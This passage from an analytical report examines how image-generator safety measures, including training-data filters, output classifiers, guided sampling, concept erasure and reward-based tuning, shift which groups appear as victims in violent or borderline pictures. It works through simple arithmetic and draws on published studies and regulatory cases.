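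Two other investigations have not produced a decision. The British communications regulator Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open at its latest update, on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January and announced it in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

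That case was still undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect the same week. Vergnolle notes that X never assessed Grok in its risk reports, and that some of the images of children depicted physical harm. None of the three regulators appears to have published a count of the violent images or of the people shown as victims.

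### Separating demand from default

A simple formula separates users' choices from the generator's. Let *r* be the share of finished pictures for which the user named the victim's group, *q* a group's share among those named victims, and *d* its default share when the user names nobody. If the generator follows the requests, the group's observed share is

*v* = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *d*.

Suppose that users name the victim in 70% of cases and choose a woman in 90% of those, while the generator's default is 30% women. Then

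*v* = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

Women are 72% of the victims, even though the generator shows men 70% of the time when users don't specify a man or a woman. Users asked for 63 of every 72 women in the pictures. Someone who collected the pictures from social media would see a strong skew towards women and might wrongly attribute it to the model's default.

Correcting a default can make the overall split less equal. With the same numbers, if the developer moved the default from 30% women to an even split, women's share of all victims would rise from 72% to 78%. If the generator never showed a woman as the victim by default, women would still be 63% of all victims. Equal defaults can still be a sensible aim, but they won't produce equal shares in circulation when most users specify whom they want to see hurt.

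An outsider could try to work backwards from the pictures to the default:

*d* = (*v* − *r* × *q*) / (1 − *r*).

This requires accurate figures for requests. With *v* at 72% and *q* at 90%, an *r* of 65% implies a default of 39% women, while an *r* of 75% implies 18%, so an error of five points in *r* changes the estimated default by about ten points. Audits avoid the problem by running unspecified prompts directly, but they can't show what users request. Only the provider has full request logs, and no provider appears to have published the figures for violent prompts.

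The formula also treats demand and default as independent, although each can affect the other. A user who wants a female victim doesn't need to ask for one if the generator nearly always supplies one. If the developer balanced the default, that user would probably start writing "a woman", and *r* would rise. The 78% in the example depends on users continuing to write the same prompts.

Users can also choose the victim by generating several pictures and keeping one. If a model shows a woman as the victim 30% of the time by default, someone who reruns a neutral prompt until a woman appears will need a little over three attempts on average. If that person posts only the last picture each time, every victim they publish is a woman, although no prompt asked for one. For pictures collected from social media, it is safer to count this kind of selection as a user request too.

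In the Grok edits, users specify the target by attaching a photograph, so *r* must be close to 1. If *r* were 95%, Grok's default could change women's share by at most five percentage points. The 81% and 80.9% therefore mainly reflect demand on X, from users who appear to be mostly men, and provide very little evidence about whom Grok would show if it had to invent a victim.

Users' requests also depend on what a tool can do. Fugardi cites the journalist Laura Bates, who found that many nudification sites could make pornographic videos from pictures of women but not from pictures of men. A log from such a site would show almost no demand for men, whatever its users wanted.

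Blocked requests have a similar effect, because they produce no picture. Suppose a filter in the example blocks half the requests that name a victim and none of the others. The share of finished pictures with a named victim falls from 70% to 54%, and women's share of the victims falls from 72% to 62%, although neither the users' preferences nor the generator's default has changed.

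## How filters and concept erasure change the mix of victims

Model defaults and user requests largely determine who gets hurt in the pictures a system could produce, but safety measures affect which of those pictures people see. A provider can remove violent images from the training data, steer the model away from violence during sampling, or block finished pictures. It can also use concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as blood. Any of these measures can reduce the number of victims shown, but the mix changes only if the measure removes victims from some groups at a higher rate than others.

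### The arithmetic of unequal removal

A group's pass rate is the fraction of its pictures that remain after a measure has been applied. If group *i* had a share *s*ᵢ of the victims before and has a pass rate *p*ᵢ, its share afterwards is

*s*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ / Σ (*s*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a generator produces 600 pictures with a male victim and 400 with a female one. A filter that passes 10% of each leaves 60 men and 40 women. It has removed nine-tenths of the violent pictures, but women are still 40% of the victims. If it passes 10% of the men and 5% of the women, 60 men and 20 women remain, and women's share falls to 25%.

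A filter changes the ratio of women to men among depicted victims by a factor equal to the women's pass rate divided by the men's. A strict filter can therefore shift the mix a lot even if it seems to treat the groups alike. Suppose women are 40% of victims before filtering. Blocking 95% of the images of women and 90% of the images of men halves the ratio of women to men, which lowers women's share to 25%. Blocking 10% and 5%, also a five-point difference, lowers it only to 38.7%.

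Most products use several measures in a row, and their pass rates multiply. If three successive filters each pass women at 90% of the rate for men, an even split between women and men becomes 42% women, although none of the filters looks very unequal by itself.

### Filters on the training data

Filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data can make a model show fewer women. OpenAI removed such images from the data for DALL·E 2. To test the filters, it trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version showed more men than women, and the filtered version showed almost only men.

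OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the dataset might show women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

Pass rates of 86% for women and 94% for men would turn an even split into about 48% women. If the unfiltered model had shown chief executives as men 80% of the time, the same pass rates would raise that share to only about 81%. The change OpenAI saw seems to have been larger. The filters may have removed a far larger share of the pictures of female executives than of women in general, or the sampling process may have amplified a small difference.

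The two percentages also combine the sexual and violent filters, which could have opposite effects on women's share of the captions. Suppose the sexual filter removed 13% of the captions with "woman" and 1% of those with "man". The violence filter would then have removed a further 1% and 5%, and by itself would have raised women's share.

OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly every image that broke its rules, even though this caused many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the rules. Pictures of frightened or slightly injured people seem likely to have been among those wrongly removed. A filter for explicit violence could therefore also remove many of the borderline pictures from which a model might learn who gets hurt.

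To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Dogs then make up a third of what is left, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real dataset, another classifier estimated how much more likely each image was to come from the unfiltered data than from the filtered data, and OpenAI used that ratio as the image's weight. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels.

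Reweighting the filtered images restores women's overall frequency, but not necessarily their share of the victims. If the filter removes injured women and the weights compensate by favoring images of women in offices and kitchens, women become rarer as victims while the word "woman" is as common as before. The opposite could also happen, because images that resemble the removed ones get the highest weights. A picture of a bruised woman that narrowly passed the filter might count several times. OpenAI's test measured caption words, so it can't show which effect was stronger.

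When OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for DALL·E 3, it added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The system card gives no figures for how these changes affected the share of women, and does not separate the effects of relaxing the violence and sexual content filters.

Filtering also doesn't reliably remove all victims from the output. Friedrich and colleagues found that 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe after their strictest filtering. The remaining pictures could show a different mix of victims than the pictures the filter prevented.

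### Removing children from the data

A filter can change the apparent age of victims even when it has nothing to do with violence. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training sets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used harmless prompts for a child wearing glasses to test how this filtering affects a model.

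Researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images and captions. The best found 94% of the children in one dataset, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. They then trained models from scratch on two datasets, with and without this filter, and asked people to judge the generated children's ages.

| Training data | Average age without the filter | Average age with the filter |
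|---|---|---|
| CC3M, captioned web images | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| LAION-Face, web images with faces | 7.4 | 15.4 |

The filtered models could still produce figures that people accepted as children, but most looked like teenagers. Prompts for "mother" also produced older women. Creţu and colleagues explain that if a filter catches some kinds of pictures in a category more often than others, the remaining pictures are biased, however large the dataset is.

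A filter that misses one group more often than another can greatly change the mix of victims. If a dataset has 300 pictures of young children and 100 of teenagers, and a filter misses 2% of the young children and 20% of the teenagers, then 6 pictures of young children and 20 of teenagers remain. The teenagers' share rises from 25% to 77%.

The experiment did not include violent scenes. If the same shift applies to them, a prompt for a child sheltering from an air raid would tend to produce a teenager, and a mother carrying a small child out of the rubble would look older. Auditors who found few young children among the victims could mistake this side effect for a decision to protect children. A filter with fewer false alarms eliminated the change in mothers' ages on LAION-Face, so some of these effects come from wrongly removing pictures of adults. But on CC3M, the more precise filter made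 it harder to generate playgrounds.

### Filters on finished pictures

An output filter blocks a finished picture if a classifier labels it unsafe. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* tested Stable Diffusion using captions from web images as prompts. Women appeared alone or with other women in 35.04% of the original images, but captions from such images accounted for 51.61% of the outputs that the safety checker flagged. For men, the figures were 42.26% and 35.48%.

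These percentages fit a total of 31 flagged outputs (16 for women, 11 for men and 4 for images with both), not the reported 36. The true share for women could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. If the checker had flagged outputs without regard to sex, it would have flagged at least 16 for women about 4% of the time. The labels describe the people in the original photographs, and the generated pictures may have shown someone else.

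Even if the difference is real, it hardly affected what users would see. The checker flagged about 1.0% of the outputs for women and 0.6% of those for men, so women's share of the single-sex pictures fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. The same relative difference would matter much more for prompts that the checker often blocks. If equal numbers of pictures showed male and female victims, and the checker blocked 40% of those with men and 70% of those with women, women would be the victims in one-third of the remaining pictures.

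Tests on artworks make it easier to tell a biased classifier from a biased generator, because every flag counts as a mistake. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of the three classifiers wrongly flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a nudity detector to measure how sexualised generated people were, and acknowledges that the detector may have the same bias.

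*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) recommends that developers design filters both to block images above a threshold and to minimise differences in treatment between groups. This would directly address unequal pass rates, but if the model already showed mostly one group as victims, that imbalance would remain, because equal pass rates preserve whatever mix reaches the filter.

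### Blocked pictures of transgender people

Filters can also nearly remove a small group from a model's output. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, gave three image generators prompts that combined gender identities with ordinary situations, such as a corporate event or a visit to a park. Stable Diffusion replaced some pictures with a black square and a warning about unsafe content, most often for the identity "transgender". The same prompt could give three pictures and one black square, so its wording did not trigger the filter.

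DALL·E 2 refused, before generating anything, some prompts describing a smiling person stroking a dog on a couch when they included the word "cisgender", "trans" or "transgender". It accepted the same sentence with just "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues suspect that the combination of "stroking" and a word about gender identity triggered the filter.

The researchers did not report how often each identity was blocked, so pass rates can't be calculated. Some of the blocked pictures may actually have been explicit, since annotators found nudity in 12% of the pictures for trans identities across the three generators. That share was significantly higher than for prompts that did not mention whether the person was trans or cisgender.

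When a filter refuses a prompt, the user gets no picture, whatever the model's defaults are. If a prompt filter refused "a transgender woman after an assault", a charity could not use that prompt to illustrate a report on hate crime, even if the scene contained no visible injury. The existing tests cover harmless scenes and don't measure how often filters refuse prompts for violent ones.

### Steering away from unsafe images during sampling

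A provider can also change a picture while it forms. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended the guidance formula with a third noise prediction, *ε*(unsafe), based on a list of unwanted terms that includes "violence", "suffering", "blood" and "weapons". In a simplified form, the sampler uses

*ε*(blank) + *w* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(blank) − *γ*], where *γ* = *μ* × [*ε*(unsafe) − *ε*(blank)].

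The factor *μ* is calculated separately for each part of the picture. It is zero where the prompt does not lead towards the unwanted terms, so those parts change little.

To test for differences between groups, Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body". Without suppression, an average of 35% of the images showed explicit nudity. Japan had the highest rate, at over 75%. With strong suppression, the average fell to 9.25% and Japan's rate to 12.0%.

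The gap between Japan's nudity rate and the average fell from over 40 percentage points to under 3. Cutting every rate to a quarter would also have narrowed the gap, from 40 points to 10. But Japan's rate fell more steeply than most, to about 16% of its former level, compared with 26% on average. Japan's share of all the nude images therefore fell from about 4.3% to 2.6%. An equal share would be 2%.

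Countries with high rates before the suppression still tended to have high rates after it, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean the countries kept the same order). Schramowski and colleagues concluded that the method reduces the bias but can't remove it without larger changes to the images.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual images out of its training data. With the country prompts, it produced nudity in 12% of images, compared with 36% for the older model. With violence-related prompts, however, classifiers flagged 44% of its images as inappropriate, compared with 43% for the older model. The models differed in other ways too, but removing sexual images evidently did not make the newer one less violent.

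### What steering does to a victim

The method can also suppress violence. Its settings differ in strength and in how many sampling steps pass before it begins to act.

| Setting | Steps before suppression begins | Images flagged for violence-related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43% |
| Weak | 15 | 36% |
| Medium | 10 | 23% |
| Strong | 7 | 17% |
| Maximum | 0 | 14% |

Schramowski and colleagues think most of the images flagged at the maximum setting were false alarms. If false alarms made up 14 percentage points of every figure in the table, the strong setting would have removed about nine-tenths of the real cases. The weak setting usually removed splashes of blood, but not severe injuries.

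The delay may affect who is shown as the victim. In the models that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, a person's sex usually became recognisable within the first 10 to 20% of steps (5 to 10 steps out of 50). If Stable Diffusion behaves similarly, the weak setting begins only after the victim's sex is fixed, so it would remove the blood and leave the same person. The maximum setting acts from the start and could produce a different person or nobody. Schramowski and colleagues did not count victims, so this is a prediction.

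Unlike blocking, steering still gives the user a picture. It can turn an explicit scene into a borderline one, with the same victim frightened but no longer bleeding. If steering softens 90% of the pictures of men and 95% of the pictures of women in the earlier example of 600 men and 400 women, the remaining explicit pictures show 60 men and 20 women, or 25% women. The softened pictures show 540 men and 380 women, or 41% women. The share of women can therefore fall well below the original 40% in the remaining explicit pictures while barely changing in the much larger number of softened ones, provided steering keeps the same victim.

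When DALL·E 3's output classifier flagged a picture as sexually suggestive, the system reran the prompt and steered away from whatever had triggered the flag. OpenAI had found that unrequested suggestive content was particularly noticeable in pictures of women. If a user asked for two men chasing "someone", the system would probably rerun the prompt more often when the victim was a woman. Some of the reruns could then show a man instead, which would lower women's share of victims without the user seeing a blocked picture.

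### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure changes a model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the altered model. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on UCE, a method that edits the layers where the prompt influences the picture so that "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. Other inputs can still bring back nude images, so the paper's own method, RECE, calculates the input that best restores the erased concept, erases that as well, and repeats.

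They generated one image for each of the 4,703 prompts collected by Schramowski and colleagues, and used a detector to count exposed body parts it classed as female or male. The last three columns below come from those counts.

| Method | Female parts | Male parts | Female parts remaining | Male parts remaining | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 77 | 37 | 38% | 66% | 68% |
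| UCE | 37 | 27 | 18% | 48% | 58% |
| ESD | 15 | 13 | 7% | 23% | 54% |
| RECE | 8 | 10 | 4% | 18% | 44% |
| Concept ablation | 7 | 19 | 3% | 34% | 27% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 4 | 24% | 7% | 92% |

Five of the six methods removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, while Selective Amnesia did the opposite. Concept ablation left mostly male nudity. RECE left the two sexes close to balanced, but only because it removed a much larger share of the female nudity, so a balanced result doesn't prove that a method treats the sexes equally.

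These are counts of body parts, and one person can contribute several. Bare chests, which many rules permit, made up 46 of the 56 male parts counted for the unaltered model. The counts after erasure are small, so the ranking of the best methods could easily change in a second test.

Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model associating the erased word more closely with women than with men. When they generated 60 images from the single word "nudity", the detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part. Erasing "nudity" therefore removed mostly nude women, while nude men still appeared.

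The same mechanism could apply to violence. If a model mainly associates "violence" with a man beating a woman, erasing the concept might remove more of the female victims and leave a larger share of men among those that remain. If the model associates it with soldiers or gangs, male victims might disappear first. In either case, erasure would most reduce depictions of the model's usual victim, and could even reverse the skew.

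Erasure may also remove the person along with the harm. When Gong and colleagues gave the UCE model the prompt "nudity", it produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. An equivalent result for "assault" would be a picture of an empty car park. An audit that counted only the remaining victims would then miss most of the change.

Developers can make erasure more selective. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for erasing "naked man" or "naked woman" while largely preserving the other. Developers could in principle use this method to remove male and female victims more evenly. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, includes a bias score for sex and ethnicity that measures how far a model's bias has moved from that of the original model. The score can reveal whether erasure changed the bias, but a model that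 keeps a strong existing skew would not score badly.

### From nudity to violence

Recent tests cover violence but mainly measure whether it disappears. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, compares success rates across seven categories of unsafe content.

| Method | Success with sexual content | Success with violence |
|---|---|---|
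| UCE | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| RECE | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| SAFREE | 85.0% | 48.3% |

All four methods did worse on violence. The percentages are consistent with 60 judgements per category, which would give the violence figures a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, the gap for UCE and SAFREE is unlikely to be due to chance. These methods fail on violence about half the time, so many victims would remain in the output. The comparison does not break down the results by who appears in the images.

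For newer models, even more of the evidence concerns nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) reports tests of its method on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, but only for removing nudity. The method learns from safe images made by an image editor, and the paper lists possible bias in those images as a question for future work. If an editor tended to change the victim's apparent sex or skin colour while removing a wound, the altered model might learn that change too.

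Existing output filters may also be weaker at recognising violence than sexual content. In a set of unsafe images discussed in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), image classifiers recognised 99.5% of the sexual images but only 58.8% of the violent ones. *Adversarial Nibbler* also notes that Stable Diffusion's own checker focuses on sexual content and will probably miss violence. A checker that ignores violence would let through nearly all violent images, whoever the victim is, so its bias about nudity would affect the mix of victims only where a violent scene also looked sexual.

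The nudity findings apply most directly to violent images through that overlap. A sexual-content filter could flag a woman in torn clothes but not a man in torn clothes. This could explain the earlier work cited by Balestri, in which commercial systems allowed violent images of men more readily than comparable images of women. But a violence classifier that reacts differently to the two sexes could also produce that result.

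Findings about sexual content apply to other violent scenes only if the signs of violence differ between groups in a similar way. Nudity rules often treat female and male chests differently, whereas blood and weapons count as violent whoever is in the picture. But the kind of violence shown can still vary with the victim's sex. Suppose 1,000 pictures each show one victim, 600 of them male and 400 female. Half of the men appear in bloody scenes, compared with a fifth of the women, who more often appear frightened or bruised. A filter that blocks 90% of the bloody pictures and 10% of the others, regardless of sex, would leave 300 men and 296 women, reducing the male share of victims from 60% to about 50%.

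| Victims | Bloody scenes before | Bloody scenes after | Mild scenes before | Mild scenes after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 30 | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| Women | 80 | 8 | 320 | 288 | 296 |

The filter treats men and women in similar scenes identically, but it removes half the male victims and only about a quarter of the female ones. Women's share of victims therefore rises from 40% to almost 50%, whereas a filter biased against pictures of women would lower it. Filtering could also change the racial mix of victims. In the Philadelphia broadcasts that Beard and colleagues studied, coverage of Black victims was more likely to be graphic, so a model trained on similar material might lose more of its Black victims to a gore filter.

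Concept erasure would change the mix of victims only if the erased word evoked one group of victims, as "nudity" evoked women in Gong and colleagues' test. "Blood" might evoke injured men and "abuse" injured women, so erasing one word could shift the same model's mix of victims in the opposite direction from erasing the other.

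## Whether safety training changes who is hurt in milder scenes

Safety training changes what a model produces, whereas filters block or remove pictures. This training follows the main training run and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or respond with milder pictures, which are often borderline output. The pictures could become milder without any change in who gets hurt. If a model tended to show women bleeding after a robbery, the same model might tend to show women cowering after safety training.

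### The hypothesis

During safety training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model towards those with higher scores. Suppose the score falls when a picture contains gore but doesn't depend on the victim's sex, age or skin colour. The training then favours no group over another, so the mix of victims in borderline pictures should stay the same.

Published studies tend to measure the success of safety training by how much harm it removes. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), for example, trains an image model mainly on prompts for nudity. It reports rates of inappropriate content in seven categories, including violence, and checks that the model still follows harmless prompts well.

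A developer can also instruct a safety system to check for stereotypes. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that inspects each generated image and rewrites the prompt if the image is unsafe. The model's instructions list "harmful stereotypes" alongside violence and weapons. But it checks one image at a time, so it can't detect a skew that appears only across many images. A single picture of a frightened woman in a car park is unremarkable, even if the generator shows a woman in 95 out of 100 pictures of that scene.

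The hypothesis can be made exact. In a standard idealisation of training with a score, the new probability of a picture is

*p*₁(picture) ∝ *p*₀(picture) × exp(score/*β*),

where *p*₀ is its probability before training and *β* limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. If the score depends only on gore, all mild pictures for a given prompt are multiplied by the same factor. The ratio of women to men among the victims in those pictures therefore stays the same.

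Real safety training may make a picture less violent but keep the person in it, which gives a different result. In the invented example below, a model generates 1,000 pictures of a robbery before training and 1,000 after.

| Pictures | Male victims | Female victims | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gory, before training | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Mild, before training | 240 | 360 | 60% |
| All, before training | 540 | 460 | 46% |
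| All mild, if the old kinds of mild picture replace the gory ones | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| All mild, if training removes the blood and keeps each victim | 540 | 460 | 46% |

If the model produces more of the mild pictures it made before training, women remain 60% of the victims in mild scenes, but their share of all victims rises from 46% to 60%. If it keeps each victim and removes the blood, women's share of all victims stays at 46%, but their share in mild scenes falls from 60% to 46%. The score ignores sex in both cases, so a change in who is hurt in mild scenes is not enough to show that safety training treats men and women differently.

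### Reasons to expect a change

Safety training could also protect some groups more than others. A developer might penalise violence against children or minorities especially heavily, or raters might find a bruised woman more disturbing than a bruised man. The model would then refuse or soften those scenes more often, which would change the mix of victims in the same way as a filter with unequal pass rates. *TIDIER* (2026), which presents a method for repairing hateful prompts, tests whether the repaired prompts keep protected identities, because suppressing too much can harm the groups a safety system is meant to protect. The method still produces some false positives.

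Diversity instructions are another possible cause. If a developer tells a system to vary the people it shows, the instruction may apply to violent scenes as well as to images of doctors and lawyers. It could make the victims more varied and also change who is shown as the attacker.

Safety training may also replace the victim by accident. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe targets chosen in advance. If the model shows a certain person by default for a target, that person could replace the original victim.

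Some safety methods also damage the abilities a model needs to keep two people's roles apart. The same paper compares seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE cut the scores for colours from 0.37 to 0.18 and for numbers of objects from 0.45 to 0.29, while VISU left both almost unchanged. A model that puts colours on the wrong objects might also give the attacker's features to the victim, though the comparison did not test this.

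### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how often each group is shown as the victim in mild violent scenes generated by the same image or video model before and after safety training. Tang and colleagues' accident scenes differ between commercial models, but those differences can't isolate the effect of safety training because the models also differ in many other ways.

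*DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the design needed to test whether safety training changes who is shown as the victim. It compares the original SDXL image model with versions aligned by two training methods, using hateful prompts about race, disability and gender. But it compares whether the pictures are hateful or respectful, so it would not show whether a model that once depicted a bleeding woman now depicts a frightened woman, a frightened man or nobody.

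### Tuning one video model with different scores

The closest experiment concerns preference tuning, which trains a model to make pictures that people like. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned one video model separately with each of three reward models, which are programs that score pictures, usually after learning from people's choices between them. The base model and the test prompts stayed the same, so the differences between the tuned versions come from the reward model.

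The prompts named the person's ethnicity but not their sex, as in "an East Asian person is baking cookies". They covered 42 verbs and seven ethnic groups. Cai and colleagues measured the gap between the sexes as

(men − women) / (men + women),

so a score of 0 means equal numbers and a score of 1 means only men. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts it to men's share.

| Version of the video model | Gap score | Men's share |
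|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% |

Each change was towards the gender that the reward model scored higher. In Cai and colleagues' test on matched pictures of men and women, HPSv2.0 scored men about 0.6 standard deviations higher, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore each scored women about 0.1 standard deviations higher.

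The strength of a reward model's preference for one sex poorly predicted the size of the change. HPSv2.0's strong preference multiplied the ratio of men to women by 2.4, while HPSv2.1's slight preference divided it by almost 6. A developer who found a slight preference in a reward model could wrongly conclude that it would have little effect.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the preference could cause the change by building two more reward models from 2.94 million pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair showed the same action and ethnicity but different sexes. The reward model trained to prefer men raised men's share in the videos to 98%, and the one trained to prefer women lowered it to 65%.

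These results are evidence against the assumption that training for some other quality doesn't change the sex of the people shown. They don't test whether safety training changes who is hurt, because nobody trained the model to avoid violence. The verbs include "hit", "kick" and "cry", but the main results average them with harmless ones such as "read" and "shop". In a prompt such as "a person is hitting", the main character is the attacker, so counting main characters would miss the victim.

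The results for ethnicity are harder to use because some of the reported scores are below −0.4, although the lowest score possible under the published formula is −0.14, for a group that never appears. The sex labels look much more reliable, since they matched the label chosen by most human annotators in 99% of the videos checked.

### When a score changes the person

A reward model can change who appears in a picture even if the prompt and the image model stay fixed. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Bias at the End of the Score* by adjusting only the starting noise. They first found noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they changed the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score for the picture.

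When the researchers raised the score from the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the pictures that began with someone who wasn't white ended with someone labelled white. With HPS, another reward model, 89.2% did. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women became men. When the researchers lowered the score instead, the people who weren't white mostly stayed that way, which suggests that the reward caused the shift.

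Harmlessness ratings probably don't explain the shift towards white. The people who rated ImageReward's training pictures scored them for harmlessness, realism and how well they matched the prompt. The ratings for HPS did not include harmlessness, yet HPS moved even more depicted people towards white than ImageReward did.

The researchers assigned race and sex labels by using the image encoder CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of real people. HPS was also built from CLIP, so the labels and the HPS scores may share some errors.

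The experiment used harmless prompts, but a similar change could happen wherever a system picks the highest-scoring of several mild pictures. If the scorer generally favours white people, the pictures it selects of an assault would show white victims more often. Another reward model, VQAScore, would probably have a different effect, because it ranked white people higher for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones. The tests did not include the word "victim", which might count as either.

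Optimising with PickScore also raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Safety training against sexual content, if added afterwards, would therefore have more pictures of women to change.

### Stereotypes after early guardrails

Evidence that stereotypes survive safety measures goes back to the first widely used image generators. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of several descriptions. "A person stealing" produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features, while emotional people looked like white women.

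The researchers also examined DALL·E and concluded that it still produced stereotypes despite the guardrails OpenAI had added against them. This fits the idea that safety measures can leave old associations in place. But the study did not compare the same DALL·E model with and without its guardrails, so they may have weakened the stereotypes without removing them. The researchers also deliberately chose striking examples, and a face captioned "a person stealing" shows a wrongdoer, not a victim.

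### Pictures more harmful than their prompts

A user can ask for something mild and get something worse. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, call this harm amplification and define it as

*H*(picture) > *H*(prompt) + *τ*,

where *H* measures harmfulness and *τ* is a margin that the developer chooses. One of their examples is the prompt "Person venting frustration", for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a picture with a splatter of blood.

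To look for differences between men and women, the study used 1,125 pairs of prompts and pictures from *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public contest to find failures in image generators. Five or six trained raters judged the prompt and the picture in each pair separately. The study counted a pair as amplification if more raters called the picture violent than called the prompt violent. Comparing each picture with its own prompt partly controls for users asking for more violent scenes with one sex than with the other.

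Pictures of women were significantly more likely than pictures of men to be more sexual than their prompts (*p* < 0.001). For violence, the difference between the sexes was not significant (*p* = 0.492). That doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and it is a weak test of who is shown as the victim because the researchers labeled each picture by the majority sex among its faces and discarded ties. They would exclude a picture of one man attacking one woman, and count a picture of two men attacking a woman as male.

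The study did not compare models before and after safety training, so it provides no direct evidence for or against the hypothesis. It does suggest that training against sexual content, like filtering it, could alter pictures with female victims more often than others. It gives no reason to expect such a difference from training against blood alone.

### What safety classifiers miss outside the West

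The *Going PLACES* project collected 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures that participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India considered harmful. Some of these pictures show mild suffering that the prompt didn't describe. The prompt "an indian kid playing in an construction" produced pictures of children working on building sites. Prompts about everyday life often produced poverty and dirt, sometimes even when they indicated a high social position. In a workshop example, a prompt about an Indian man eating with his hands on a street produced a partly unclothed person who looked malnourished, sitting in the road.

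The researchers ran the submitted pictures through ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier that scores images for violence, sexual content and dangerous content. It rated 55.5% of them safe.

| Harm reported by the participant | Share that ShieldGemma 2 rated safe |
|---|---|
| Violent or graphic imagery | 48.8% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0% |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 55.9% |
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85.5% |

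If a developer used this classifier as the score in safety training, half of the pictures reported for stereotypes would get no penalty, which supports the premise that a safety score can be unaffected by who is shown suffering. The other half would get a penalty even though the classifier has no category for stereotypes. Training on such a score could therefore still change who is shown, for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

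All participants used the same interface and the same seven models, which included several versions of Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. The project did not compare any model with a version that lacked safety training. The participants were looking for failures, so the collection shows what kinds of picture the models can produce but not how often. It contains no count of victims by group.

### Suffering children and white doctors

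Pictures made for health and aid campaigns are among the clearest examples of borderline output. They often show hunger, illness or rescue without blood, so safety training against gore would not change most of them.

Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, asked Midjourney 5.1 for "doctors help children in Africa". The prompt did not mention skin colour, but the results reproduced the "white saviour" image of white outsiders caring for suffering African children. One picture showed an elephant as the doctor. The paper is a commentary with a few pictures and no counts, so it can't establish how strongly Midjourney defaulted to this image.

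According to *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, a blog report on Alenichev's work, an AI system refused a prompt for Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children. A more complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but as Alenichev kept revising it, the doctor became white and the children Black.

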